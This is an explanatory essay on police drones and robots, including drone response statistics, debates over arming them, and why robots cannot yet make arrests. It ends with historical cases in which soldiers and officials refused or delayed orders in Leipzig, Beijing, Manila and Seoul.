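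South Korea planned a trial of three robot guards at a prison in Pohang in 2012. The wheeled robots, about 1.5 metres tall, were meant to patrol corridors, look for signs of violence or self-harm, and let prisoners speak to staff. Their developers did not intend them to restrain anyone. If two prisoners fought, a robot could call for help, but human guards would have to separate them.

### What keeps a wearer at home

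A locked cell holds a prisoner who is determined to leave, even while the guard is asleep, but someone wearing a tag can still choose to leave home. Suppose the penalty for a breach is 28 days in prison. If half of all breaches lead to prison, the expected penalty for leaving home is 14 days, but if only one in 20 does, it is 1.4 days. Better sensors do not change the expected penalty unless someone acts on the alerts.

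Fear of arrest is probably not the only reason people comply. A migrant may attend a hearing because she hopes to win her case, and a man on a curfew may obey it to keep his job. Wearers may also overestimate the chance that a breach will send them to prison, which could help explain why curfew tags seem to reduce reoffending even though many breaches have no recorded consequence.

As with unpaid speeding fines, the work left for officers depends on how many people stop complying. The Ministry of Justice expects the new sentencing law to add about 4,200 bail breaches a year that end in custody, including some by people on tags. The police have received no extra money to deal with them. If a third of the people on tags in England and Wales cut the strap in the same week, the police would have more than 9,000 people to find.

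## What police drones and robots can do

In late 2026, police machines are used mostly for detection. A drone could help police look for someone who has cut off an electronic tag, but officers would still have to physically detain him. Brandon Henderson, an American defence lawyer quoted in Fernández's *Called 911?*, says a drone "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene, or put hands on a patient".

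Police and manufacturers often call these machines "autonomous", but the word can mean several things. A person steers a remote-controlled machine. A supervised machine steers itself while a person watches and can take over. An automatic machine acts without a person watching each case.

| Task | Control | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying to an emergency call | Supervised in newer systems, remote-controlled in older ones | Routine in many American cities |
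| Following a suspect | Supervised or remote-controlled | Drones do it in China and the United States |
| Patrolling | Supervised robots on the ground | Small numbers, partly for show |
| Checking faces | Automatic comparison, then an officer acts | A feature of robots in Hangzhou, but not of drones in Orlando or St. Louis |
| Giving orders by loudspeaker | Remote-controlled when an officer speaks | Occasional |
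| Opening doors and searching rooms | Mostly remote-controlled | Raids and sieges |
| Disabling or injuring someone | Remote-controlled | Very rare |

### Drones sent to emergency calls

In 2018, Chula Vista, near San Diego, became the first American city to send drones to emergency calls. An officer in a control room listens to calls as they come in and can launch a drone from a rooftop before anyone has assigned a patrol car. Officers on their way to the scene watch the video on their phones. In 2019, callers reported a man waving a gun, but the drone's operator saw him use it to light a cigarette. Chula Vista Police Department (2026) suggests that this information may have saved his life.

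Several other cities have published figures, though they don't all count the same things.

| City | Drones | Flights | Drone arrived first | No officer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, 2018 to May 2026 | About 7 | 25,000 | 69% | 19% |
| Schenectady, 2025 to June 2026 | – | 1,529 | 57% | 33% |
| Cincinnati, 2026 | 25 | – | – | 21% |
| Orlando, first months | 11 | Over 900 | 43% | – |

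The Schenectady figures come from *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), an article by the drone manufacturer Brinc. The Cincinnati figures come from a conference session that another manufacturer, Skydio, sponsored, as Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* (2026) notes. Reyes reports the Orlando figures in *'Keep our community safe'*. A department can also raise the share of calls that need no officer by sending its drones to trivial calls more often.

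Reported arrival times also need careful reading. Chula Vista reports an average of 97 seconds, but only for flights in which the drone arrived before the patrol. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) reports that drones take an average of four to five minutes to reach emergency calls, and officers six to nine. In St. Louis, a police spokesman said drones could arrive within 70 seconds of dispatch. At their top speed of about 35 miles an hour, they can cover at most 0.7 miles in that time, and the city so far launches them from only two sites.

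The best evidence on how quickly police drones respond comes from a randomised trial by the criminologist Scott Mourtgos in Philadelphia and Montgomery County, Maryland. Fernández reports that drones reached calls such as a theft or vandalism in progress about two minutes faster than the usual response. The trial could not establish whether this was worth the expense and the loss of privacy.

New York's programme began in November 2024 with two drones at each of five police commands, according to AVweb's *NYPD Taps Drones For Airborne Police Work*. *NYPD launches anti-drone defense unit for use at World Cup* (Parascandola, 2026) reports that the police flew 2,075 first-responder missions in the first three months of 2026, 14% fewer than the 2,408 that amNewYork reported for the same months of 2025. It is unclear what counts as a first-responder mission. A watchdog group complained to StateScoop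 that nobody outside the police could tell how many flights answered emergency calls and how many were patrols (quoted in DroneXL, 2025).

### Calls closed without an officer

A drone that closes one call in five mostly does so by showing that there is nothing for officers to do, rather than by replacing them. In Cincinnati, for example, officers turned back because the cars had left the scene of a collision or someone had already cleared an obstruction from the road.

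The St. Louis police drone responded to its first 911 call on 4 November 2026, after someone reported a person knocking on doors and walking through alleys. The drone found nobody, and the police called off the officers who were on their way. STL.News' *St. Louis Police Drone Responds to First 911 Call* (2026) reports that staff also phoned the caller, who said the person had gone. The phone call alone might have been enough for the police to call off the officers.

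The savings are also modest so far. Chula Vista has recently flown about 2,700 missions a year. If patrols didn't need to attend 19% of them, the drones saved about 500 trips a year. The programme costs $1.5 million a year to run, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program* (2026), which works out at about $3,000 for each trip saved. The city also gets other benefits, such as earlier warning of weapons, but its acting police chief says emergency calls still need "a real police officer".

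Police can sometimes deal with a person through a drone. Thubron's *Police drones will respond to emergencies before officers in Detroit area* reports that officers in Dearborn, near Detroit, can speak through the drone to people at the scene instead of going there. Chula Vista used drones in 2020 to broadcast health announcements to homeless encampments, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). A spoken request from a drone may be enough to make someone turn down loud music, but if the person ignores it, an officer has to come.

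### Who flies the drone

Pilots fly Chula Vista's main drones, but the city also owns one that can launch, navigate and return to its box by itself. Newer programmes rely on drones like it. In Orlando, a drone can fly to a set of coordinates and follow a vehicle automatically, while a pilot in the control room can take over with a mouse or a games controller. "The human increasingly is not flying the drone," Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says in Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. She adds that a person often still manages the video.

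New York has tested a system in which gunshot sensors send the location of a shot directly to a drone. A police spokesman told Police1 that this was an autonomous response, but also said that pilots would fly the drones to the scene.

One operator can watch several self-flying drones, so a department may need fewer people per flight. But the drones still need staff. Cincinnati moved officers from patrol to the control room to run its drones, which made some of their colleagues sceptical at first.

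American police need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. More than 1,000 public safety agencies, most of them police forces, had one by February 2026. The FAA made waivers easier to get in April 2025 and issued more in the next ten months than in the previous seven years combined, according to TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US* (2026). Fewer agencies fly drones routinely than hold waivers, because an agency can hold a waiver without owning a working fleet. St. Louis, for example, bought six drones but had only four ready to fly when its programme started, according to KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday* (2026).

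Drones are still poorly suited to constant patrol. St. Louis's police chief ruled it out because the batteries run down too quickly, according to Nelson's *St. Louis PD aims to launch DFR unit*. New Orleans police made 916 drone flights in 2025, averaging 19 minutes each, as NOPD's *2025 Drone Annual Report* records. That is about 290 hours in the air, or less than an hour a day for the whole city.

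Police can use short drone flights for more than emergencies. A Chula Vista police spokesman says the department's drones only go to high-priority calls, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation found that they often went to calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. In October 2026, San Francisco's police commission advanced a policy that would allow flights for investigations and "community outreach", despite a room full of opponents, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026).

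St. Louis does not allow face recognition on its drones without a new policy. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union points out that police could run recorded video through face recognition later, so the rules for stored footage matter as much as the equipment on the drone.

### Patrol robots in China and the United States

China's best-documented police humanoid is Bin Xiaoxin, which police in Hangzhou's Binjiang district presented in March 2025. It belongs to a network that also includes drones, four-legged robots and driverless cars. Weber reports that the machines can recognise faces and make three-dimensional records of crime scenes. The police want enough of them to keep patrols running around the clock while some recharge. This is evidence of what the police have bought and hope to do with it, which is weaker than a record of patrols and results.

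Chinese police robots may not make arrests, but Weber notes that they may guide people. Some machines could do more. In late 2024, media showed the RT-G, a spherical robot, rolling alongside police officers in Wenzhou. According to reports at the time, it could carry a net launcher and tear gas. A year later, the Chinese company EngineAI released a video of its T800 humanoid kicking the company's chief executive to the floor.

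Neither case contradicts Weber. The Wenzhou footage showed a patrol, not the capture of a suspect, and the EngineAI video was a company's demonstration on a willing man in protective padding. Weber describes what the police allow, while these companies were showing what their machines could do. However, a net that stops someone running away would be physical force, even if an officer then had to make the arrest.

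Weber also imagines a dissident getting into her self-driving car, which locks the doors and takes her to a police station. No humanoid robot would have to overpower her, but she would have to get into the car first.

American patrol robots have been more limited. *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity* (Guariglia, 2021) describes one as a "robot snitch" that looks like a rolling dustbin and flags people rather than arresting them. New York's police tried a similar robot, accompanied by officers, in the Times Square subway station from 2023 to early 2024.

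Police also send robots and small drones into buildings. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot can open doors with an optional arm. Gizmodo reports that New York dropped Spot in 2021 after a public outcry and brought it back in 2023. In National City, next to Chula Vista, a police team sends a small drone through a building to look for people before officers go in.

### Dallas and San Francisco

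In July 2016, a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine other people, then hid in a college building. After negotiations failed, officers attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and set off the charge. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that this was the first time American police had used a robot to kill a suspect. The robot let officers kill him without coming within range of his gun, but people made every decision, including when to detonate.

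San Francisco considered allowing such killings in 2022, after a new California law required police to list their military equipment and get public approval for its use. On 29 November, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and there was no alternative. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later.

The criminologist Michael White told Har and Lauer that companies had developed body cameras with face recognition and special explosives for ending sieges, but that police departments had not wanted them.

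### The argument over arming police drones

The debate over arming police drones and robots returned in 2026, partly because so many departments had drones by then. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, gives the EFF's case for banning lethal weapons, pepper spray, rubber bullets and tasers on these machines. He argues that whether police arm their drones now depends more on manufacturers' principles than on law.

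Adam Bry, the head of Skydio, said in a podcast that it was "ultimately misguided" for a technology company to ban customers from uses it disliked. The remark suggests that Skydio would be reluctant to stop a customer from arming police drones, but it does not show that the company plans to arm them itself, because Bry was answering a question about the military.

Early trials are most likely in schools. The EFF reports that the company Campus Guardian Angel planned pilots in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, using drones that could distract a gunman, crash into him or shoot an irritant at him. Drones kept in a school could reach a gunman before police arrived. The EFF objects that the demonstrations it has seen online mostly involve stationary mannequins, and that a gunman shooting at a small moving drone could hit children fleeing behind it. In 2022 Axon, which makes tasers, paused work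 on a taser drone for schools after a backlash in which most of its ethics board resigned.

Supporters of armed police robots can argue that an officer at a screen is in no danger and so has less reason to shoot out of fear. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, raises the concern that police may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. It adds that weapons can misfire and that someone could hack the system. It also thinks supporters have reason to want rules, because one bad incident could turn the public against unarmed robots too.

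The National Police Association (2026) supports a bill in Congress for a trial of "non-lethal" drones in dangerous situations. The association says the drones would carry only devices such as cameras and sensors. Hundreds of departments already fly drones with these, so it's unclear what the trial would add unless "non-lethal" also covered something like a taser. A 2018 law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA permits it. The association says this law generally prevents police from flying drones in federal airspace, but the thousands of police flights in New York and Chula Vista show that it doesn't.

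Given this restriction, Guariglia (2026) overstates the problem in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* by writing that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones. But the FAA can grant exceptions, and the rule does not apply to ground robots. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not ban less lethal ones. A Montana proposal would stop anyone, including the police, from arming robots, whereas New York's bill covers only civilians, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

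In January 2026, congressional negotiators added a ban on arming long-range drones to a Department of Homeland Security spending bill. The department's Coast Guard was buying large drones of a type that the military arms with missiles. Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard had shared no plans to arm its own. St. Louis's ban on armed drones is part of a policy that the police board approved four to one, and the board could remove the ban with another vote.

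## Why arresting a person is harder to automate than killing one

An armed police drone could injure or kill a suspect, but it couldn't take him to a cell. Killing and arresting both involve physical force, the last step in the enforcement chain, but killing is much closer to being automated. Drones kill people in Ukraine every day, while no police force is known to have a robot that can arrest someone who resists.

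### What each task requires

A strike drone needs a target, a path to it and an explosive charge. It touches the target once, when it explodes.

An arrest can last for hours. Officers have to get hold of a person who may be running or struggling, and use enough force to stop him without badly injuring him. They then handcuff him, search him, put him in a vehicle and guard him until someone decides what happens next.

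To help set fitness standards for police, Canadian researchers filmed 91 officers arresting instructors who played a resisting suspect in a bar. *Technical-tactical behavior analysis of general duty police officers during non-compliant suspect apprehensions* reports that the arrests took 7.3 seconds on average. Nearly all the officers began with a two-handed pull, and most squatted or knelt to finish. In a separate test, the researchers pulled on 55 officers until they lost their balance, which took an average of 54 kilograms of force at the wrist and 30 at the middle of the back. Real arrests can be harder, because the instructors were told to stay standing for only three to five seconds, and the researchers left out handcuffing to avoid injuries.

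Engineers can easily build a machine that pulls with 54 kilograms of force, but it is much harder to build one that stops before it injures someone. *Physical Twins* (2026), a paper on robots that move people, lists the limits of human joints and the risk of dislocating them among the main safety concerns. It also says that most robot shoulders turn around fixed axes, unlike the human ball-and-socket joint, so a robot can't simply copy an officer's movements.

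Researchers working on robots that touch people also tend to assume that the person is willing. In prominent examples such as feeding, dressing and bathing, the person stays passive, according to *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025). *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes people as an uncertain part of the control problem even when they share the robot's goal, whereas a suspect who resists arrest is trying to make the robot fail.

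| Requirement | Strike | Arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Follow one target | Feel how a body moves and resists |
| Hands | None | Hold, handcuff and search |
| Balance | Keep flying | Stay upright while someone pushes and pulls |
| Power | Enough for one flight | Enough for the struggle, transport and custody |
| Reliability | Another drone can follow a miss | One mistake can cripple or kill the suspect |

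Most arrests don't involve a serious struggle. The Journalist's Resource describes a study of American police in which fewer than 1% of arrests required force, and 61% of the suspects involved had no reported or observed injuries. An older study in Phoenix, sponsored by the National Institute of Justice, found some physical force in 22% of adult custody arrests. The two studies probably counted different things as force.

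Some people submit to arrest because they expect to lose a fight. Police Magazine's *Strength in Numbers* recommends two officers for each suspect, partly because the suspect is then less likely to resist. A robot would lose this advantage once people knew it couldn't win a struggle. People can also start resisting after the arrest. Corrections1, a website for prison and jail staff, describes a study of resisting detainees in which about a third of the incidents involved staff forcing someone out of a cell.

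### How far armies have automated killing

*How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) attributes 75 to 85% of casualties in Ukraine's frontline zone to drones. Army Technology (2026) reports that Ukraine claims 819,737 drone strikes in 2025. The government awards units points for kills, which gives them a reason to claim as many as they can.

Drone automation has spread mainly because both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. A person still chooses the target, but software can steer the drone over the last stretch if the link fails. Trench Art reports that Ukraine began using this software on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025 and in medium-range ones in 2026. Some AI-guided drones still depend on outside help. A Ukrainian colonel told LB.ua (2026) that two Russian V2U drones crashed after the reconnaissance drone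 that supplied their targets was shot down.

Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said in July 2025 that it had used only drones and ground robots to take a Russian position and capture the soldiers there. Its commanders later said that a robot with a machine gun had held another position for 45 days. Operators controlled these machines remotely.

Israel has used remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza border since about 2008. In 2022, it installed devices in the West Bank that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track a target, and a soldier decides whether to fire. Such weapons are vulnerable. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to disable guns on the Gaza border.

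| Weapon | What a person does | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with AI guidance | Chooses the target | Steers the last stretch if the link fails |
| Armed ground robot | Controls it remotely and decides to fire | May help with driving and aiming |
| Gun at a fixed post | Chooses the target and decides to fire | Helps to track the target |

Armies can use unreliable weapons because they can try again, but a robot that failed in seven out of ten arrests would be useless to the police. If each drone has a 30% chance of hitting its target and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of nine drones hits is 1 − 0.7^9, or 96%. At $10,000 each, slightly more than the price Horowitz and colleagues give for the American-supplied Hornet, nine drones would cost $90,000.

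War also makes it easier to choose targets. Most people near the front line are soldiers, but a police drone over a protest would have to pick out one person among thousands whom the police must not harm.

### Why robots lag behind software

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at draughts or on intelligence tests but struggled to match a one-year-old's perception and movement, which is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined these skills for far longer than abstract reasoning, so people don't notice how difficult they are.

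Some physical skills are also much easier for robots than others. Humanoid robots beat human records in races from 100 to 1,500 metres in August 2026, but it was still hard to find factory work for them, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026). In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, whereas picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes separating two pieces of fabric as a demanding test of grip. A robot searching a suspect would have to handle clothing while the suspect was wearing it.

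*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) explains why robots are better at moving around than at handling things. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Moving around also involves no contact forces, and skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably. A strike mostly requires moving to the right place, and the explosion makes up for a small error. An arrest requires handling from the moment the robot touches the suspect.

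Robots also have less training data than language models, which developers trained on text that people had already written. No comparable record exists of what people feel through their hands. Khaleej Times' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a training centre where people use headsets and handheld controllers to guide humanoids through simple tasks. A novice may need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50. Data on suspects who resist arrest would be even harder to collect, because people would have to fight the robots and might get hurt.

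The robots' hardware is another limitation. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid needs a person to change its hands for different tasks. Lee also worries about wear, and gives the example of an elbow motor that fails after a week, so the whole robot has to go back to the factory.

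A developer can copy improved software to every compatible robot, but a manufacturer has to build each body. Companies shipped about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to the Reuters investigation, and about 19,000 more in the first half of 2026, according to Realtid's *Trots bakåtvolter och kung fu*. Cotra thinks the software is probably the main obstacle, while Lee thinks current hands and bodies also fall well short. An update could make the robots police already own much more capable if Cotra is right, but police would have to buy new ones if Lee is right.

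### What robots could do in 2026

Most of the best results come from factories and laboratories, and the companies usually measured their own robots. The last three rows come from Rivière and Denain's review, which includes some older demonstrations.

| Robot and task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Agibot, handling parts in a tablet factory | No errors in 2,283 tasks | About 13 seconds a task |
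| Xiaomi, supplying nuts in a car factory | 90.2% in March, 98% by July | 76 seconds a cycle in March |
| Xiaomi, sorting flexible console panels | 90% | Not disclosed |
| Figure, sorting packages | About 95% | Four times slower than a worker |
| Physical Intelligence, folding harder items such as jeans | 75% | At least ten times slower than a person for jeans |
| Physical Intelligence, precise tasks such as using a key | About 52% on average | Five times slower than a person with the key |

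*Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (CnTechPost, 2026) reports that the robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error. It could still fail occasionally, since a robot with a true error rate of one in 760 would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Eight Agibot robots later worked around the clock in the same company's factory from 23 to 28 June, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). This is strong evidence that humanoids can do repetitive work in a place arranged for them.

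The failure rate of Xiaomi's robot also fell quickly, from 9.8% to 2% in about four months, and the company puts the human rate at about 1%, as Christa reports in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that at 76 seconds a cycle, the robot would fail nearly eight times in an eight-hour shift and a person nearly four. Xiaomi did not disclose how often someone had to intervene.

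An arrest has many steps, so even a 98% success rate on each would be poor. If there were ten steps, a robot would complete the whole arrest only 0.98^10, or 82%, of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 99% of the time. A manager at the robot company Keenon told Realtid that reaching 80% on a task was relatively easy, but reaching 99.9% was a real test of engineering. None of the robots in the table was handling something that fought back.

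Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rivière and Denain list humanoids priced from $13,500 to $130,000. The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups cites an estimate from Todd (2025), *How quickly could robots scale up?*, that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 as production grows. Todd assumes that a $100,000 robot works around the clock for three years, and expects a thousandfold increase in production to cut its price to $10,000. The table shows the hourly costs that follow from his assumptions.

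| Cost per hour | Early 2025 | After production grows |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $3.80 | $0.38 |
| Maintenance | $3.80 | $0.38 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Computing | $10.00 | Close to zero |
| Total | About $18 | About $0.80 |

If a robot worked only eight hours a day, its purchase price per hour of work would be three times as high. Todd's lower figure also applies to a robot that can replace a worker, which current robots often can't. Jacobs reports that, according to UBTech, the Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker.

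### Law, liability and public reaction

Some of the obstacles to arrest robots are legal. The law professor Elizabeth Joh says in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions* that the law on police force assumes a human is deciding about an immediate threat to people. An officer can say he used force because he feared for his life, but that reason doesn't apply to a robot. If a robot broke a suspect's arm, a court would also have to decide whether the operator, the police department or the manufacturer was responsible.

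*Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) adds that police, unlike soldiers, are not fighting a hostile enemy and must respect constitutional limits. An article in Common Dreams (2022) proposes a stricter rule that would ban police robots from using any force, including pushing or nudging people, which would prevent them from arresting anyone who resisted. Police unions might oppose robots that replaced their members, or welcome ones that spared them injuries. They have had little reason to take a position on arrest robots because none works yet.

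These obstacles do more to explain why police rarely kill with robots than why robots don't make arrests. American police have been able to kill by remote control since at least 2016, when Dallas police did so, but the Policing Project notes that they have not done it since. They have used robots for other tasks in confrontations. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) reports that the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used one in 2016 to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker.

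The main obstacle to robot arrests is, for now, technical. If law and public reaction were the main obstacles, such robots should have appeared where those obstacles are weaker. Chinese authorities spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, according to the Reuters investigation, but the robots still struggle with anything outside their programmed routines. Armies would also have a use for a machine that could seize a prisoner. Law and public opinion could matter much more once the robots work.

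### How long the lag could last

Published forecasts cover robots and automation in general, not arrests.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI and robots that can sustain themselves without human labour | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | The same | Less than 10% within 20 years; median of 50 years |
| Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree | A breakthrough for humanoids comparable to ChatGPT | Up to 10 years |

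Cotra and Lee are forecasting something much harder than automating arrests, since the machines they describe would also have to run mines and chip factories. Robots that can make arrests could therefore arrive well before either date.

Manufacturing need not hold police robots back for long. Todd estimates that converted car factories could produce about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years, though he accepts it could take much longer. A police force needs far fewer. If production doubled every year from 20,000 in 2025, it would reach about 2.6 million in 2032, more than the number of uniformed police in China. Military research could also bring police robots sooner. Joh says in The Regulatory Review's *The Future of Policing* (2017) that what armies develop often reaches the police.

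Robots may not have to imitate officers to make arrests. Several machines could surround a suspect, or, as Weber imagines, his self-driving car could lock him in. Police could start by sending robots only to people likely to cooperate, and keep officers for the rest.

Lee is cautious because useful machines often spread more slowly than their early success suggests. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company grew, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He also points to Waymo's self-driving cars, which handled 99% of situations correctly long before they were reliable enough to work without a driver. An arrest robot would probably have the same problem, because the rarest situations it faced would include the most violent ones.

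Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers before fully autonomous robot factories appear, because directing workers requires only better software. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. In policing, officers would follow a program's instructions through an earpiece. The program could plan the arrest, but an officer would still have to be willing to carry it out.

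### Ruling by threat of death

A government with enough armed drones could try to do without arrests by threatening to kill anyone who disobeyed. Such a threat can even produce prisoners, as when the Russian soldiers captured by the Ukrainian brigade in 2025 surrendered to machines that couldn't have restrained them. A drone could order a dissident to walk to a police station, but if he lay down in the road instead, the drone could only kill him or leave him there.

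The threat could work for clearing a square or enforcing a curfew, where the government mainly wants people to stay away. It works badly for collecting taxes, because killing taxpayers removes the income the government wants to tax. In the earlier speeding example, 2,000 of 100,000 drivers ignored their fines. A government that killed them all would lose 2,000 workers a year over unpaid fines and give their families a reason to revolt. If it killed only a few, many drivers might decide the risk was worth taking.

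A single extreme penalty also gives people little reason to limit their offences. If hiding income and shooting a tax inspector are both punishable by death, someone caught hiding income has little to lose by shooting the inspector. England had more than 200 capital offences around 1800, and juries often undervalued stolen goods so that thieves would not hang. If drones killed offenders without a trial, no jury could spare them, and minor offenders would have even more reason to fight.

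Mistaken killings also could not be undone, whereas Australia could refund the people Robodebt had wrongly charged. A system that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people would condemn about 10,000 in every million, so obeying the law would no longer keep people safe. A ruler who lived on oil revenue would lose less income by killing people than one who depended on taxes, but he would still need workers or machines to run the wells.

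## What happened when soldiers, police and officials refused orders

No robot can yet arrest someone who resists, so a ruler who wants to jail his opponents still needs people to do it. La Boétie, Hume and Sharp thought this dependence restrained rulers, and people who warn about automated police assume they were right. Four crises, in Leipzig, Beijing, Manila and Seoul, tested that assumption.

### Leipzig, October 1989

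East Germany's leaders intended to prevent a demonstration in Leipzig on Monday 9 October 1989. The party leader, Erich Honecker, had told local officials the day before to prevent any further unrest. They assembled a force of about 8,000, including police, soldiers, Stasi units and the party's factory militias, according to the historian Hertle in *„Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen“*. If people marched anyway, the plan was to split the column, surround the parts and arrest the leaders.

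More than 70,000 people marched, about nine for every member of the force. At 6.35pm the police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister's agreement to protect his own men instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, the senior party official in charge, then ordered the force to do nothing unless the demonstrators became violent. He phoned Egon Krenz, one of the leaders in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station.

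These commanders asked permission to hold back, or waited for an answer until it no longer mattered, but they did not openly disobey. The militias came closer to outright refusal. Five of their companies mustered only 40 to 58% of their strength because about half the men had stayed at home or changed sides.

Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the will to act, so the missing militiamen may have made little difference. Three days earlier the police had expected up to 50,000 demonstrators, and the ministry in Berlin watched the march on live video, so lack of information was not the main problem.

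### Beijing, May and June 1989

The Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused much more openly that spring, and the army went ahead without him. On 18 May 1989, he received an order to send 15,000 troops of his 38th Group Army into Beijing, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, to impose martial law. According to Human Rights in China's transcript of his trial, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he thought the protests needed a political solution and that soldiers could not separate good people from bad ones in a crowd. He was also personally unwilling to take part.

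His superiors insisted that he at least pass the order on. He telephoned it to the army's political commissar, the Communist Party's representative in its command, and left others to decide who would lead the troops.

*Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) reports that fellow officers changed Xu's mind the next day and he began giving instructions. He did not know that the leadership had already decided overnight to remove him. On 20 May his army tried to enter the city under another commander, but crowds stopped it. According to *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* in The New York Times, soldiers fired on protesters and bystanders on 3 and 4 June, killing hundreds of people and, by some estimates, thousands. Xu went to prison for five years.

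Xu argued in his defence that the troops would have gone in whether he commanded them or not. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the troops did go in without him. The Chinese army pairs its commanders with commissars, so a second senior man was already in place. News of Xu's refusal reached the students at once and distracted other commanders, but the refusal did not prevent the killing.

### Manila, February 1986

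In the Philippines, one refusal made the next easier. On 22 February 1986 the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of the armed forces, Fidel Ramos, broke with President Ferdinand Marcos and took refuge in two military camps in Manila. Civilians filled the roads around the camps. The next day the crowd and a line of parked cars stopped a column of marines.

By the morning of 24 February, Colonel Braulio Balbas had a brigade of about 1,000 marines, with howitzers and mortars, facing the rebels in Camp Crame. *Forgotten heroes of 1986 Edsa revolt* (Martial Law Chronicles Project, 2014) reports that the army commander ordered him to fire at 9am, and Balbas said he was still positioning the guns. He gave the same answer at 9.20 and 9.40. In between, he asked the head of the marines whether the palace had approved the order, and was told it had. When Balbas objected that shelling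 the camp would kill thousands of civilians, his superior left the decision to him. The marines withdrew at about 11am.

This account comes from a report that Balbas wrote a week later for Ramos, who by then was head of the armed forces. Balbas therefore had good reason to present himself as reluctant all along, but his guns certainly did not fire.

Earlier that morning, Colonel Antonio Sotelo, who was supposed to attack the rebels in Camp Crame, had landed his helicopter gunships there and joined them. A reporter for The Christian Science Monitor had seen fewer than 200 defenders shortly before, so Sotelo was not simply joining the stronger side. Marcos fled the country the following day.

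Conscience was only part of the reason these officers refused their orders. Inquirer's *Edsa ’86* argues that they could not bring themselves to kill Ramos, whom they considered their true leader. They might have obeyed an order to fire on somebody else.

### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea at 10.27pm on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to stop parliament from voting against it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how some officers held back. The special forces' helicopters needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it at 10.46pm, and twice more, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. His refusals delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring lawmakers out of the parliament building, told his troops to wait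 on the far side of a bridge. Parliament voted to lift martial law at 1.02am.

The National Assembly's vote to end martial law might not have been enough by itself. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar vote, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. But Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it.

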